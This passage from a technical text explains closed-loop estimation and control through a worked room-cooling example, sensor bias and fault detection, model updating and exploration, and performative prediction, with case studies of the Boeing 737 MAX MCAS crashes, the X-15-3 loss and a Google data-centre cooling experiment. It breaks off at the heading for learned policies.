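Other researchers adjust R while the system runs. The tracker in *MotionSync* (2026) starts with an R based on the network's confidence, then raises or lowers it according to the size of recent innovations. The correction is deliberately cautious because many objects stay in view only briefly. The paper derives that if the true variance is c times the starting value, the correction settles at the cube root of c. If a network's errors have eight times the expected variance, R would therefore only double. *CalibTrack* (2026), which tracks pedestrians with several cameras, instead trains a separate module to predict the variance of each detection from its context. This can improve both calibration and tracking, but the module is also learned, so its predictions could be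 wrong in unfamiliar conditions too.

*Physical AI* distinguishes explicit estimation, which calculates quantities such as a robot's velocity and its contact with the ground, from implicit estimation, in which a network works from a history of observations. Robots that use implicit estimation have no separate estimate to check, so engineers can't simply compare an estimated velocity with a measured one.

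### A biased sensor inside a loop

A *bias*, a constant error in one direction, does not average out over time as random noise does. In the cooling example, take d = 0.3 and set u to the reading. If the sensor reads 1 degree low, the controller receives x − 1 and cools too little. The room settles where x = 0.9·x − 0.5·(x − 1) + 0.3, which is 1.33 degrees above target, while the display shows 0.33.

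Both would be at 0.5 with a healthy sensor, so the fault has made the room hotter and the display look better. Other rules respond differently to the same fault:

| Rule | Room, healthy sensor | Room, sensor 1 degree low | Display, sensor 1 degree low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule, u = 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Feedback, u = reading | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Feedback with an integral term | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

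The schedule ignores the sensor, so the room stays on target and the fault shows up as an off-target reading on the display. With an integral term, the display ends up exactly on target while the room is a full degree too hot, so an operator who trusted the display would have no reason to look further.

A Kalman filter helps only a little. With a gain (K) of 1/3, its estimate settles 0.83 degrees below the true temperature, but the variance it calculates is still 0.33, which implies a typical error of 0.58 degrees.

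### Detecting a faulty sensor

The innovation can be used to check a sensor against the model. In the worked example, its variance should be P + R = 1.5, so its standard deviation is 1.22 degrees. A reading of 3.0 is unremarkable because it is only one degree above the prediction, but a reading of 30 is 23 standard deviations above it. A simple rule, called a *gate*, can discard any reading more than three standard deviations from the prediction. The gate also depends on R, so if a network understates R, the gate becomes too narrow and the filter discards good measurements.

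The 1-degree bias is much harder to catch because it makes the innovations average −0.25, which is small compared with their normal scatter. It takes about 96 readings, or eight hours, before the average is two standard errors from zero. Even then, the cause is unclear, because a drop in load from 0.3 to 0.2 with a healthy sensor would produce exactly the same average and the same displayed value of 0.33.

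A second, equally noisy thermometer would reveal the disagreement sooner, after about eight readings, or 40 minutes. Two thermometers can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. A third allows a majority vote, which can fail if two share the same fault. A meter on the equipment's power supply might be more useful than either addition, because it would show whether the load had really dropped.

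### Active sensing

In *active sensing*, the system acts to get better measurements. A robot moves its camera to look behind a box, or a car edges forward at a junction where a hedge blocks the view. The cooling system cannot use its valve this way. In the equation for the reading, a bias of b has the same effect as an extra load of 0.1·b, so no sequence of cooling commands can distinguish them.

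Turning off both the equipment and the extra cooling would separate them, because the load would then be zero. The room would drift towards 0 and the faulty sensor's reading towards −1. Starting from 1.33, the room would take about two hours to come within a tenth of a degree of 0. Someone has to decide whether the test is worth two hours without the equipment.

Trivedi and colleagues see active sensing mainly as a way to save energy and computing. A system could measure a small part of its surroundings, predict the rest and use its actions to decide where to measure next. They warn that this needs close monitoring because errors can cascade around the loop. For example, a wrong estimate could point a camera in the wrong direction, so that it misses the evidence that would have corrected the estimate.

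### The Boeing 737 MAX

A biased sensor contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes by feeding false measurements to an automatic loop, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Shneiderman cites this flight-control software as excessive automation. MCAS used fixed rules rather than machine learning, but a learned controller with the same input would have had the same problem because it would also have depended on a false measurement.

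The aircraft's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which affected how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, MCAS acted when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. It moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees, so a full movement took about nine seconds. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up and the measured angle was still high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one.

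Lion Air flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The official Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), found that an engineer had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor the day before with one that a repair company had most likely miscalibrated. From the take-off roll onwards, the flight recorder stored a difference of about 21 degrees between the left and right sensors. The pilots never saw this difference because a software error limited the warning message to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen.

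According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the MCAS software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but not fully at the end. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The reading from its left sensor had jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's, and MCAS had again pushed the nose down.

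Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", the second of four severity levels, and this rating did not require a second sensor. The rating depended on pilots responding correctly, and KNKT says Boeing expected them to do so within three seconds. In the simulator tests for this assessment, engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding in a false angle. The NTSB notes that test pilots therefore never faced the other effects of a false reading, including a stall warning and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. In effect, Boeing relied on pilots to detect a faulty sensor that the software didn't check, without telling them that the software existed.

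The single sensor is only part of the explanation. KNKT lists nine contributing factors, including the repair, the incomplete maintenance log, and how the crew handled the aircraft and worked together.

Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. The FAA says the threshold allows for normal differences in the sensors and in the airflow on the two sides. A smaller bias can therefore go undetected. Within the threshold, the software uses the median of the two current readings and its own previous result, which suppresses a signal that jumps up and down.

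The comparison matters because a sensor's electronics can detect a broken wire but not a bent vane or a bad calibration. The FAA calls data from these undetected faults "valid erroneous". If the electronics detect a broken circuit, MCAS continues on the other sensor alone. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and the redesign would limit MCAS to a single nose-down command if it happened.

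### When nobody reads the instruments

The same aircraft had flown to Jakarta the night before the crash with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down on that flight too, but the crew noticed the stabiliser moving on its own, switched off its motor and flew on, turning the trim wheel by hand. The captain had talked to the engineer about the new sensor before take-off, and KNKT believes this helped him identify the problem. The software could not have got this information from any instrument on the aircraft. The crew later left the stall warning and the procedure they had used out of their log entry, so neither the maintenance staff nor the next crew knew about them.

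An operator on site also has cues that don't come from the sensor, such as the sound of a pump or the warmth of a room. Extra sensors can give automatic systems similar cues, ideally by working on a different principle. But cues that seem independent may not be. During the accident flight, the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, but the controller's radar display got this figure from the aircraft. The false angle had also distorted the airspeed and altitude readings on the captain's side, so one faulty vane seemed to be several separate problems.

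People also recognise impossible values. An airliner climbing normally after takeoff isn't flying at an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees, and a simple software limit could have rejected that reading. The same limit might have accepted the Lion Air sensor's readings, since a value that is wrong by 21 degrees can still be believable. Limits and gates can also reject correct readings. If a fire in the cooling example raised the temperature by ten degrees between readings, the gate would discard the new reading, while a person would probably go and look.

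People's knowledge of things that no sensor measures is the hardest to replace. The co-author whose study was cold knew that his kitchen ovens were warming the thermostat, but the thermostat could not detect the cause. Engineers can add a sensor for any influence they think of, and a persistent innovation can reveal that something else has changed, but not what. In the cooling example, an average innovation of −0.25 could mean that the thermometer has drifted or that someone has switched off a machine, and an operator could find out which by opening the door.

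## Updating the model from the results of the system's own actions

An automatic system can change its model when its predictions don't match the readings. In the cooling example, it can lower the heat load in its model from 0.3 to 0.2, after which readings and predictions agree again. This is the right correction if someone has switched off a machine. If the thermometer has drifted, the same correction hides the fault, because the innovation (the difference between reading and prediction) that might have revealed it now averages zero. The room stays too hot.

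### State updates and model updates

A Kalman filter revises its estimate of the temperature at every reading, but it does not change the numbers in its model, such as the 0.5 for the effect of the valve. Updating the model means changing these numbers. New readings soon correct a wrong state estimate, but a wrong model spoils every prediction until a person or the system corrects it.

It is often unclear which of the two an error calls for. Suppose the room is 2 degrees above target and the controller sets u = 2. The model predicts 0.9·2 − 0.5·2 + 0.3 = 1.1, but the sensor then reads 1.3. The extra 0.2 could be sensor noise, in which case the model needs no change. The load could have risen from 0.3 to 0.5. Or the valve could have clogged, so each unit of cooling removes 0.4 degrees instead of 0.5. Each explanation fits the error exactly, and distinguishing them requires readings at other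 settings. With u = 0, for example, a clogged valve would not affect the reading, but a higher load would still add 0.2 degrees.

### Methods and their time scales

*Recursive least squares* adjusts a few numbers slightly after each reading, without storing the old readings. It is essentially a Kalman filter for the model's coefficients. Suppose only the valve's effect is in doubt. Let b be the current estimate of it, W the variance of that estimate, S the variance of the random error in one step, and e the reading minus the prediction. Then

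new b = b − e·u·W/(S + u²·W)

new W = W·S/(S + u²·W)

In the example above, e = 0.2 and u = 2. If W is 0.01 and S is 0.04, b falls from 0.5 to 0.45, halfway to the value that would explain the whole error, and W falls to 0.005. The next correction would go only a third of the way. If u had been 0, b would not have changed, because a valve that doesn't move gives no information about its strength.

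As W shrinks, new readings barely change the estimate, even if the valve later clogs. Engineers therefore often multiply the weight of old readings by a fixed factor at each step. A factor of 0.99 gives the method a memory of about 100 steps, or eight hours in the cooling example. But if the valve barely moves for a day, the old readings lose weight while the new ones add almost no information. W then grows eighteenfold, and a few noisy readings can push the estimate far from the true value.

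Recalibrating a digital twin usually means fitting physical quantities in a detailed simulation, such as the amount of dirt in a heat exchanger, to recent measurements. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) describes twins that solve the fitting problem and the control problem repeatedly over a moving window of time. Detailed simulations are often too slow for this, so a *surrogate*, a faster model that imitates the detailed one, has to replace them. The surrogate must remain accurate when the fitted quantities change as well as when the state does. Otherwise each recalibration would require a new surrogate.

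A neural network may have millions of weights, so a few readings can't determine them. Engineers usually collect operating data for days or months, retrain the network on a separate computer and then replace the old version. If they use only recent data, the new network may lose what the old one had learned about rare conditions.

| Update | What changes | Data | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|---|
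| State estimate | The estimated temperature | The latest reading | Every step |
| Recursive least squares | A few coefficients | The latest reading, with a memory of hours or days | Every step, or only after a large error |
| Twin recalibration | Physical quantities in a simulation | A recent window of measurements | Minutes to months |
| Network retraining | Most or all weights | Operating records | Days to months |

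The intervals are rough and depend mainly on how quickly the plant changes.

### A perfect fit and an unstable loop

All of these methods learn from data that the controller has helped to produce, and such data can be much less informative than they look. In the cooling example, set the load to zero to keep the arithmetic simple. If the controller always sets u = x, every reading obeys

x[t+1] = 0.9·x[t] − 0.5·x[t] = 0.4·x[t]

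Suppose a learning system has to find a and b in x[t+1] = a·x[t] − b·u[t]. Because u always equals x, the data determine only the difference, a − b = 0.4. The pairs (0.5, 0.1) and (1.4, 1.0) fit as well as the true pair, (0.9, 0.5). Collecting readings for a year instead of a day doesn't help, and neither do random changes in the load, because u still equals x.

Suppose the system settles on (0.5, 0.1), which fits every reading but describes a room that cools quickly by itself and has a weak valve. If the aim is to remove any deviation in one step, the gain k must satisfy a − b·k = 0, so the system chooses k = 5. The right gain for the real room is 1.8. With k = 5, the controller is unstable because each deviation is multiplied by 0.9 − 0.5·5 = −1.6. A room that starts 1 degree too hot is 1.6 degrees too cold five minutes later, then 2.6 degrees too hot, then 4.1 degrees too cold.

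Underestimating the valve's effect is riskier than overestimating it. For any pair that fits, the chosen gain is 1 + 0.4/b and the real room multiplies each deviation by 0.4 − 0.2/b, so the loop is stable as long as the learned b is above about 0.14. An overestimate makes the controller respond too weakly, which loses some performance, while a severe underestimate makes it overcorrect enough to destabilise the loop.

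The failure does provide the missing information. At a gain of 5, the readings show that a − 5b = −1.6, and combining this with a − b = 0.4 gives exactly a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. Without noise, a system that updated its model at every step would choose one bad gain and then the right one. A server room can tolerate being 1.6 degrees too cold for five minutes, but many plants can't tolerate an equivalent error.

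A system can update its model at each step and act as if the latest version were true, an approach engineers call *certainty equivalence*. Lazic, Lu and colleagues pointed out in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018) that this approach can't be relied on to identify a system. The estimates may never settle, or they may settle on a wrong model that leads to permanently worse control. They cite a 1973 paper by Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark for this result.

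### Varying the action on purpose

The remedy is to add a small random number v to the action the controller would have chosen. With u = x + v, the readings obey x[t+1] = 0.4·x[t] − 0.5·v[t]. Because v is independent of x, the system can measure the valve's effect, b, separately and then find a from a − b = 0.4.

Suppose random disturbances typically move the temperature by 0.2 degrees per step and v has a typical size of 0.4. After 100 steps, or a little over eight hours, the estimate of b has a standard error of 0.05, but v raises the room's typical deviation from 0.22 to 0.31 degrees. Halving the size of v would disturb the temperature less, but it would take four times as long to reach the same standard error.

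An input is *persistently exciting* if it keeps varying enough to determine all the parameters. With two parameters, this means that over every window of some fixed length, the quantity

Σx²·Σu² − (Σx·u)²

stays above some positive minimum. When u = x it is exactly zero. Random variation isn't the only way to raise it. Changing the gain now and then works, as the unstable controller showed by accident, and so do changes of setpoint.

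In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict as *dual control*. An action both controls the plant and provides information about it, and the best action for one purpose is rarely the best for the other. In principle, a controller could calculate the best compromise by working out what it would learn from each possible action and how it would use that knowledge later, but the calculation grows so quickly with the size of the problem that it is feasible only for very small ones.

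Later researchers looked for substitutes. One method considers all the models that are consistent with the data and acts on the one that predicts the lowest cost, so the results show whether that prediction was wrong. Lazic and colleagues accept that this is optimal in the long run but call it highly impractical, because nobody can compute that model in reasonable time. Another method, *Thompson sampling*, picks a plausible model at random. According to Lazic and colleagues, most versions of these methods rely on unrealistic assumptions about stability, and in practice the plant's state can grow out of control early on.

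### Three hours of exploration in a data centre

Lazic and colleagues took a simpler approach in a large Google data centre by exploring first and controlling afterwards. The server floor had many dozens of air handling units, each with a fan and a water valve. The software had to keep temperatures and air pressures near their targets while using as little fan power and water as possible. It used a linear model, much like the one in the cooling example but with hundreds of variables, and a time step of 30 seconds.

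The cooling model initially predicted that nothing would change. For three hours, the system then adjusted every fan and valve in random steps and updated the model using recursive least squares. The engineers kept each control within a range that had been safe in past operation, and limited the size of each step to protect the hardware. Setting up the cooling of a new floor with existing methods typically took weeks.

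The team compared this model with two others trained on data collected without deliberate exploration. One was trained on a week of records from the existing controllers, 56 times as much data as this model used. The other was trained on three hours of data from certainty-equivalent control. The team then used each of the three models to control the floor for about a day. The table shows the average cost of fan power and water, in arbitrary units, when temperature and pressure were close to target.

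| Training data | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random exploration | 110.2 |
| A week of ordinary operation | 117.9 |
| Three hours of certainty-equivalent control | 140.4 |

The week of records had the same weakness as the data from u = x. The existing controllers kept the air leaving each unit a fixed amount warmer than the water entering it, so a model could learn that relationship instead of the effect of the valve.

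The tests took place on different days, with different weather and loads, so the team divided the results by water temperature and server load. In all four combinations, the certainty-equivalent model cost 18 to 31 per cent more than the exploratory one, a difference too consistent for the weather to explain. The model from ordinary records cost 3 to 12 per cent more than the exploratory one. When times further from target were included, its average cost was almost the same as the exploratory model's (116.6 against 115.9), but it held the targets less closely. Exploration therefore plausibly has a small advantage over a week of ordinary data, but the evidence comes from about a day of operation for each model.

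The exploratory controller also cost less to run on average than the existing ones, though not when the water was cool and the load was low. The team estimated a saving of about 9 per cent of the floor's cooling costs but said a precise figure would need longer experiments.

They thought the most promising improvement to the model was a mixture of several linear models for different conditions. *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (2026) similarly divides the range of workloads into eight regions, each with its own linear formula for power. The average error is 425 watts, compared with 6,050 watts for a single formula. The controller also receives a bound on the error in each region, so it can keep a wider margin where the model is less accurate. The lower error shows how well several linear formulas can approximate a curve, but not whether the curve will still be accurate a year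 later.

### Drift

*Drift* is a gradual change in the plant, its surroundings or its sensors that makes a once accurate model wrong. For example, filters clog, pumps wear and owners replace servers. Lazic and colleagues left open how to handle drift, noting only that a system used for a long time might have to explore again.

A system that tracks drift must forget old data, but it is hard to choose how fast. Suppose a slow clog in the valve lowers b from 0.5 to 0.4 over 30 days, and the controller keeps adding the random variation described above. With a memory of 1,000 steps, or three and a half days, the estimate lags behind the true value by about 0.012 and has a random error of about 0.011. With a memory of 100 steps, the lag almost disappears but the random error triples. A slow clog needs a longer memory than a sudden blockage, and which one will happen isn't known in advance.

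Drift also means that the system must keep experimenting, which keeps adding variation in temperature, whereas a plant that never changes needs only one experiment. A common compromise is to update the model only when its predictions are wrong. During normal operation, Lazic and colleagues' software updated its model only with readings that differed from the prediction by more than two standard deviations, so that data from long quiet periods didn't outweigh the informative data from exploration.

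Successful adaptation can hide a failing part. If the system learns that the valve has weakened, it opens the valve further and the room stays on target, so nobody has a reason to inspect the valve until it is fully open and can no longer compensate. *Physical AI* treats it as a distinct problem to learn from operation without hiding such hardware drift. One partial solution is to record the learned values and have someone inspect the valve when b falls below a set level.

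### Forecasts that change what they forecast

So far, the load has not depended on the model's predictions, but some quantities do. If a data centre publishes a forecast of hot afternoons and its customers move their jobs to other hours, the afternoons turn out cooler than forecast. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) studied cases like this, in which using a model changes the data it later receives. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea to work on economic forecasting that began in 1928.

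A controller also changes its own data, but its model accounts for that with the term b·u. Performativity is a problem when the model leaves out the forecast's influence on the data. Retraining then looks like a response to drift, even though the model is causing the change.

Suppose the afternoon load is d = 0.5 − s·f, where f is the forecast and s is how strongly customers react to it. Each week, the operators retrain the model by setting the next forecast to the load just observed. If s = 0.5 and the first forecast is 0.5, the next three are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.313, and the forecasts eventually settle at 0.333. If s = 1.5 and the first forecast is 0.25, the next four are 0.125, 0.313, 0.031 and 0.453. The swings grow each week, although a forecast of 0.2 would have been correct.

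A forecast of 0.2 is *performatively stable* in this case, because retraining on the data it produces gives the same forecast again. Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which repeated retraining finds such a point, and *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) states it as

ε < γ/β

ε is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, γ is how sharply the loss function curves around its minimum, and β is how strongly the slope of the loss responds to changes in the data. When the condition holds, there is only one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ε·β/γ. In the example, with a squared-error loss, γ equals β and ε equals s, so retraining settles if s is less than 1, meaning that customers' reaction is smaller than the change in the forecast.

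A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces. Suppose the load is more erratic when it is high. Forecasts that are slightly too high then have lower error, because they drive jobs away and leave a load that is easier to predict. For most purposes this would be a bad reason to publish a wrong forecast, so the lowest error isn't always the right goal either.

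Forecasts can settle even when the reaction to them is strong. If the operators with s = 1.5 set each forecast to the average of all past loads instead of the latest one, the forecasts are 0.25, 0.125, 0.219, 0.203 and 0.201, approaching 0.2. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a more general result. It treats retraining as *follow-the-leader*, a classical algorithm that picks whichever model would have done best on all past data. If the learner then chooses at random among the models from successive rounds, it reaches stability without any assumption about how people react. The random choice is necessary because a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to find. This is less attractive for a physical system, since every model that could be chosen must be safe to use.

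Averaging over all past data also conflicts with correcting for drift, which requires giving old data less weight. If forecasts start to oscillate after a change in retraining, using data from a longer period will steady them, but it will also make the system slower to detect changes in the building itself.

### The loss of X-15-3

The best-known failure of an adaptive controller happened on 15 November 1967, when the third X-15, an American rocket plane, broke up over California and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Its flight-control system adjusted its gain according to the results of its own actions. This is a simple case of the same kind of feedback, although the system did not learn a model of the aircraft.

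The X-15 flew from thick air, where a small movement of the tail has a large effect, to the edge of space, where it has almost none. No single gain suited both. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the system raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. In theory, this kept the gain just below the *critical gain*, at which the loop becomes unstable, without requiring accurate aerodynamic data.

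In the cooling example, the critical gain is 3.8, at which each deviation is multiplied by −1. If the valve became twice as strong, the critical gain would fall to 1.9, and a previously stable gain of 3 would multiply each deviation by −2.1. An X-15 re-entering the atmosphere underwent a similar change within a minute or so. The gain should have fallen quickly, but looseness in the mechanical controls hid the oscillation for a time, and the gain stayed too high.

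NASA found that the system was rarely at its critical gain and that this usually didn't matter. It was reliable over 65 flights, and pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain systems of the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. But large commands could drive the electronics to their limits, and the saturated signal then masked the small oscillation that the gain changer relied on. As a result, the system detected no instability and raised the gain when it should have lowered it.

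*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the last flight. A minute after launch, a wingtip experiment that had not gone through environmental testing began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft slowly turned sideways near the top of its climb. Adams switched to manual control of the small steering rockets but left on the adaptive system, which he should have turned off. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. Twenty-nine seconds later the aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. At 10:34:37 the adaptive system began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed, and 17 seconds later the aircraft started to break up.

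The accounts differ slightly on what finally overloaded the structure. NASA's report says it was the motions left over from the spin, which the system failed to damp. Barshi and colleagues say it was the oscillation of the control surfaces itself. Both treat the unstable adaptive loop as central to the break-up but not as what started the accident.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), rebuilt the controller in a simulation. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted sideways, spun and developed the oscillation. They then replaced the controller with a modern adaptive design that accounts for actuator limits. When an actuator saturates, this design calculates how much of the error comes from the saturation and adapts only to the rest. The simulated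 aircraft recovered and completed its flight.

The paper's conclusion that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller goes well beyond the evidence. The 80 per cent loss was an assumption about what the disturbance might have done, and the simulation didn't reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. The simulation does show that the original method of adaptation could turn a fault into a loss of control and that a known change in the method could prevent this.

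Later work by engineers at NASA and the Draper Laboratory points to a broader set of failures. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) emphasises faults in the power supply and instruments, which affected both the pilot's decisions and the aircraft. Barshi and colleagues think the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had turned the system off, and that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by ending the mission when the first malfunctions appeared.

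NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the planned adaptive control for its Space Launch System rocket borrowed concepts from the X-15. The newer design uses adaptation more modestly. It normally leaves the gain almost unchanged, raises it if the rocket strays too far from its course, and lowers it if unwanted vibrations appear.

### Noticing, trusting and approving

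An operator who runs a plant by hand notices that it has changed when the usual actions stop having the usual effect. The adaptive system in X-15-3 removed some of these signs. Pilots of the other X-15s could feel the aircraft respond when the landing gear came down, but in X-15-3 the system cancelled the effect. According to NASA, pilots appreciated the help but were uneasy about losing a familiar cue. They also generally failed to notice when electronic components broke in flight, partly because the gain adjusted to compensate. Automatic monitors can detect such changes by checking for a persistent innovation or a learned value that moves too far, but someone still has to act on the warnings. On X-15-3's last flight, a member of ground control reported unusually large movements of the controls, but the flight controller kept telling the pilot, Adams, that he was in good shape.

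People also decide which data to trust. A maintenance engineer who knows that a sensor failed on Tuesday can leave out Tuesday's readings. Software has to judge from the readings themselves, and two sensible rules for doing so conflict. The gate described earlier discards surprising readings because they may come from a faulty sensor, but the update rule used by Lazic and colleagues learns only from surprising readings because the others contain nothing new. With the gate set at three standard deviations and the update rule at two, the model could learn only from errors between those thresholds, and it would ignore a sudden real change. Lazic and colleagues instead used the median of several nearby sensors, so one broken sensor could not distort the model.

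The engineer's approval of a new model is the hardest part to replace. An engineer who saw the learned pair (0.5, 0.1) would ask why the valve had apparently lost four-fifths of its strength and why the gain should rise from 1 to 5. Software can instead limit b to a fixed range, such as 0.3 to 0.7, but if the valve does clog and b drops to 0.2, the true value falls outside the range and the system keeps using a wrong model.

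The usual tests would not detect the bad pair. Engineers often check a new model on records it hasn't learned from, or run it in *shadow mode*, where it makes predictions alongside the old system without acting. As long as the old controller sets u = x, the wrong model predicts every reading perfectly in both tests, however long they last. A better test is to change the action slightly. If the gain rises from 1 to 1.2, the wrong model predicts that each deviation will shrink to 38 per cent of its size at each step. In the real room it shrinks to 30 per cent, which is safe, and engineers can calculate the true value of b from the difference. Because real readings are noisy, the trial has to last long enough for the difference to show. Introducing a new model cautiously therefore also serves as an experiment that provides information missing from the old controller's records.

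Recent systems guard against bad model updates at different points. The tracker *MotionSync*, described earlier, corrects its measurement variance only cautiously. *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* sets the controller's margins according to the model's known error. For robots, *Physical AI* separates adapting a model from validating it and handing it over for deployment, and treats rolling out compatible versions across a fleet as a further task. This is closer to a software release process than to recursive least squares, which changes the working model at every step without a separate release step.

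Engineers can release a neural network slowly and deliberately if they retrain it every few months, but no one can review every new version of a digital twin that recalibrates every few minutes. The National Academies add that each update to a twin may require a change in how it makes decisions, so an earlier check of the controller may no longer apply. They report a gap between methods with proven guarantees, which mostly cover simplified problems, and methods that work in practice. When a twin updates every few minutes, people can only approve rules in advance, such as how far a parameter may move in a day, how large a trial step may be, and when the system must return to the last model that worked.

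## Choosing the action

An accurate state estimate and a good model are not enough to choose an action. In the cooling example, they can predict that one valve setting will leave the room 1.6 degrees above target and a stronger one 1.1 degrees above, but they cannot determine whether the cooler room is worth the extra energy. A person makes that judgement when using an advisory tool, but in a closed loop the controller has to make it.

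The table compares four kinds of controller.

| Controller | Input | Calculation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed feedback rule | Latest readings | A short formula | One action | Situations the formula leaves out |
| Model predictive control | State estimate, forecast, objective and limits | Predicts and compares the results of several plans | The first action of the best plan | A wrong model or an incomplete objective |
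| Learned policy | Readings or a state estimate | A neural network trained on demonstrations or by trial and error | One action or a short sequence | States unlike those in training |
| Vision-language-action model or language-model planner | Camera images and an instruction in words | A large network first trained on text and images | A short sequence of movements, or the next subtask in words | A moved camera or a misread instruction |

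Many systems combine several of these, for example with a slow planner that gives targets to a fast feedback rule.

### Fixed feedback rules

A fixed rule calculates the action directly from the latest readings, as u = x does. The *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), a rule for following the car ahead that is more than twenty years old, is only slightly more complicated. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give its acceleration as

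a·(1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the safety margin. The constant a limits the acceleration, and δ sets how sharply the car eases off near its target speed. With a = 1 m/s², v₀ = 15 m/s, s* = 20 m and δ = 4, a car travelling at 10 m/s accelerates at 0.55 m/s² if the gap is 40 metres and brakes at 0.20 m/s² if it is 20 metres.

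Rules like this are fast and easy to inspect, but they cover only what the formula includes. IDM has no term for changing lanes, so a car using only IDM would wait behind a broken-down lorry indefinitely. Its constants may also suit only some conditions. Dauner and colleagues found that any single target speed made the car too aggressive in some situations or too slow in others.

### Planning ahead, then planning again

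*Model predictive control* uses the model to predict the results of several possible plans. The controller discards any plan that would break a limit and scores the rest with an *objective*, a formula that rates each result. It carries out only the first action of the best plan, then measures the result and plans again. Lazic and colleagues' data-centre controller worked this way.

In the cooling example, suppose the room is at x = 2, the load is d = 0.3, and the valve has four settings, u = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The objective is to minimise the sum of the square of the next x and 0.5·u², which penalises heat and the use of cooling. The last column adds the value of this sum for the best action in the following step.

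| u | Next x | Next x² | 0.5·u² | Cost over one step | Lowest cost over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 4.41 | 0 | 4.41 | 7.77 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 0.5 | 3.06 | 5.10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 2.0 | 3.21 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 4.5 | 4.86 | 5.48 |

A controller that looks one step ahead chooses u = 1. If x must not exceed 1.3 at the next step, that limit rules out u = 0 and u = 1, so the controller chooses u = 2.

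A controller that plans two or three steps ahead chooses u = 2 even without the limit, because cooling the room now also reduces the penalty at the next step. A controller that does not plan far enough ahead can therefore choose badly even with a perfect model.

Planning doesn't always improve on a fixed rule. With no load, no limits and a valve that could take any setting, planning indefinitely far ahead would give the same actions as the rule u = 0.84·x. Planning is worth the extra calculation when there are limits to respect or forecasts to use, or when a simple formula can't capture the plant's behaviour.

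Dauner and colleagues added planning to IDM. Their planner, PDM-Closed, combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to produce 15 candidate paths. It simulates each path for four seconds and scores it on compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort. It follows the path with the best score, but makes an emergency stop if it predicts a collision on that path within two seconds. In simulated traffic that reacted to the car, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100, compared with 77 for IDM alone. Part of the gain may come from its scoring formula, which closely resembles the one used in the test.

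According to the National Academies, the methods for this kind of planning are mature when the model gives a single definite prediction. Planning with large, detailed simulations whose predictions are uncertain is still difficult.

### Why a better forecast can lead to a worse action

A forecast affects the controlled system only through the action it leads to, so a more accurate forecast can produce a worse action. Suppose the true load is 0.3, one forecaster predicts 0 and another predicts 0.5. The forecast of 0.5 is more accurate, with an error of 0.2 instead of 0.3, but in the one-step calculation it leads to u = 2. The forecast of 0 leads to the right choice, u = 1.

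If the next x may not exceed 1.3, the ranking reverses. With the forecast of 0, u = 1 appears just acceptable, and the room then reaches 1.6 degrees. With the forecast of 0.5, the controller chooses u = 2, which keeps the room at 1.1. Neither forecast has changed, so accuracy can't explain the reversal. A forecast's error matters to the decision only when it changes which action the controller chooses.

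Designers can take advantage of this. According to the National Academies, a fast substitute for a detailed simulation needn't reproduce the whole state accurately if it is accurate about the objective and the limits. But such a model may be unsuitable for any other decision. The Academies warn about digital twins that engineers build to optimise one measure of performance and later use for decisions based on a different one.

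### Learned policies

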